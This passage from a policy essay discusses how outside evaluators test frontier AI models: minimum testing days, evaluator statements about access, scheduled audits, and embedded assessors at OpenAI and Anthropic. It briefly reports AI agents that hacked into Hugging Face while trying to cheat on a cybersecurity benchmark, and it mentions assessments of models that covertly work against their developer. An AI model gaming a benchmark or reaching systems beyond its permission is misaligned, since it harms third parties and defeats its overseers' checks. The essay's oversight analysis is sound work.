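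Under the American executive order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and determines which models count as "covered frontier models", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Officials then ask participating developers to hand over those models for up to 30 days. The order doesn't publicly define "covered frontier models", so outsiders can't tell whether officials judged a model correctly.

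In the article, Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standard, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. However, the centres depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose standard they were checking than of the developers.

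Evaluators could set the grade themselves, but they may benefit from longer contracts. As a compromise, every model could start at 20 days. The developer would have to argue for a lower grade before testing begins, and evaluators could raise the grade if the first week's results justify it. Setting the grade too high delays the developer by a few weeks, while setting it too low may let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

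### Evaluators who state whether they had enough

Without setting a number beforehand, a rule could require evaluators to state, alongside their results, whether their time and access were sufficient for their conclusions. Evaluators notice problems that a count of days leaves out, such as slow logins and late checkpoints, because they have to work around them. Apollo Research did something similar to what this rule would require when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

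Some evaluators already publish part of such a statement. METR put a note on independence at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and listed what OpenAI had provided, including the model's raw written reasoning and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, promises more in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will publish which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1.

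An evaluator could use a standard form to report the days lost, the version tested, the tests it planned but did not run, and what it would have done with more time. The last two answers would be the most useful, because an evaluator that only says its time was sufficient may not know what it missed.

The weakness is that an evaluator who reports having had too little time may not get to test the next model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval rights over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports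 by new firms. New firms probably have the most to lose by objecting.

There is direct evidence that evaluators' dependence on developers affects what they write. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Tom's Guide). METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, investigated and stood by their findings, but Reuters reports that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

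The same investigation suggests that evaluators can get more time and transcripts by asking for them. METR and Redwood first planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

Several protections could make a candid statement safer:

- **Routine filing.** If every evaluator must complete the form for every model, writing "insufficient" looks less like an accusation.
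- **A second reader.** Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would be more independent.
- **Separate money.** Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.
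- **A ban on retaliation.** More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that asks for this.

The statement also needs a consequence, since a company could otherwise publish it and launch anyway. One option is to require the developer to assume that the model has any dangerous ability the evaluator could not adequately test, and to add the safeguards needed for that ability. This would give the developer a reason to allow enough time for testing.

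### The argument against tying tests to a release

Developers rush to launch models, so their staff are under pressure to finish anything that blocks a launch on time, even if the result is poor. Each new requirement before release could therefore lead to more hurried work and take up time that safety staff could have used better.

Launch-based requirements can also miss the risk from models used inside the company. Staff may use a model for months before release, and in that time someone could steal it or it could cause harm itself. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face were being tested on a benchmark, so a minimum number of days before launch would not have stopped them. Strict rules on release could also encourage a company to keep its most capable model to itself. Rules that apply only at launch may even lead staff to think that an unreleased model is safe.

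The alternative is to test and report on a schedule, for example every quarter. Safety staff could then plan around a date that doesn't move with the launch. A company would also have to test and report on an internal model that was much more capable than its public ones once staff had used it for a certain period.

With scheduled tests, a company may start using a new model well before the next test. If tests are quarterly and a company starts using a stronger model in April, the March results are the only outside evidence about that model until June. This delay is acceptable if progress is gradual and the safeguards would also suffice for models expected over the next six months or so. If AI starts to speed up AI research, quarterly tests could be too far apart.

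The counterargument is that outsiders have leverage only at release. The company wants to launch and loses money with each day of delay, so a regulator that can block the launch can insist on access. An evaluator who asks for more documents in the middle of a quarter has no approval to withhold. Findings also do the most good before release, especially if the company plans to publish the model's weights.

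But the leverage exists only where someone can stop a launch. The EU requires a risk assessment before a model goes on its market. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and does not explain how outside reviews should work. A regulator could also create leverage at other times, for example by fining companies that miss a quarterly test.

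Rushing is less of a problem for a minimum number of days than for other requirements. Staff can write a report overnight to meet a deadline, but they can't fit 20 business days into five. Testing after release can find problems that earlier testing missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, studied how it worked and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI could still fix them because the product runs on its own servers.

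### Periodic audits and embedded evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes making release one of several triggers for review. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as how the public service behaves. Each finding would come with conditions and lapse automatically when its conditions no longer held.

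The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels for how much an audit can establish. Level 1, the best of current practice, is a time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations could get work from such a system.

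An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Anthropic then named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. The evaluators' public letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report.

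OpenAI went further into detail on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors.

| Assessor | Length | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
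| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | – | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These arrangements address several complaints about short testing windows. Six weeks is 30 business days, more than the EU Code's 20, though Transluce's pilot will run over Christmas and New Year. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo adds that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

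The access still falls short of the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

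Transluce's publication limit matters most for the argument about internal models. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but only the board committee will get the full findings, and the public will learn nothing specific about that model.

Deeper access also produces more material than people can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the Hugging Face investigators as saying they had to "heavily delegate" analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. An embedded evaluator therefore needs enough staff as well as enough time.

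### What a minimum adds to each design

A minimum sets the starting budget for a stopping rule, so a tester can't stop while the success curve is still flat before the first success. If poor tools flatten the curve and the test ends too soon, a minimum number of days still gives staff time to read the failed runs and find the fault. A minimum number of tokens wouldn't help much, because the model would use them with the same poor tools.

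When minimums are graded, the lowest one matters most, because it is the only testing guaranteed for a new model that a developer has passed off as an update. Two rounds of fixes and reruns would take about 12 days with a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra. Ten business days, which span 14 calendar days, would be just enough for that, but five would be too few.

A minimum makes it easier for an evaluator to be honest about how much time it had. The evaluator can simply report that it received, say, 12 of the required 20 days, whereas without a minimum it has to ask the company for each extra day, and a complaint sounds ungrateful. Even if the evaluator keeps quiet to protect its next contract, the shortfall will still be clear from the testing dates.

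Embedded evaluators who already have logins and know the systems could use the whole minimum to test the new model. They can also look at the months of internal use that a minimum before release doesn't cover. But the pilots that embed them are short and voluntary, so a company can let them lapse, while a minimum set by law would remain.

A minimum can also interfere with the other designs. A developer that has provided 20 days may refuse to give more time to a tester whose curve is still rising, so the rule must state that reaching the minimum does not end the test. Minimums also use up evaluators' time. The team with 240 working days would have none left for periodic reviews if it gave 20 days to each of twelve models. With graded minimums it would have 60 days left, enough for a 15-day review every quarter.
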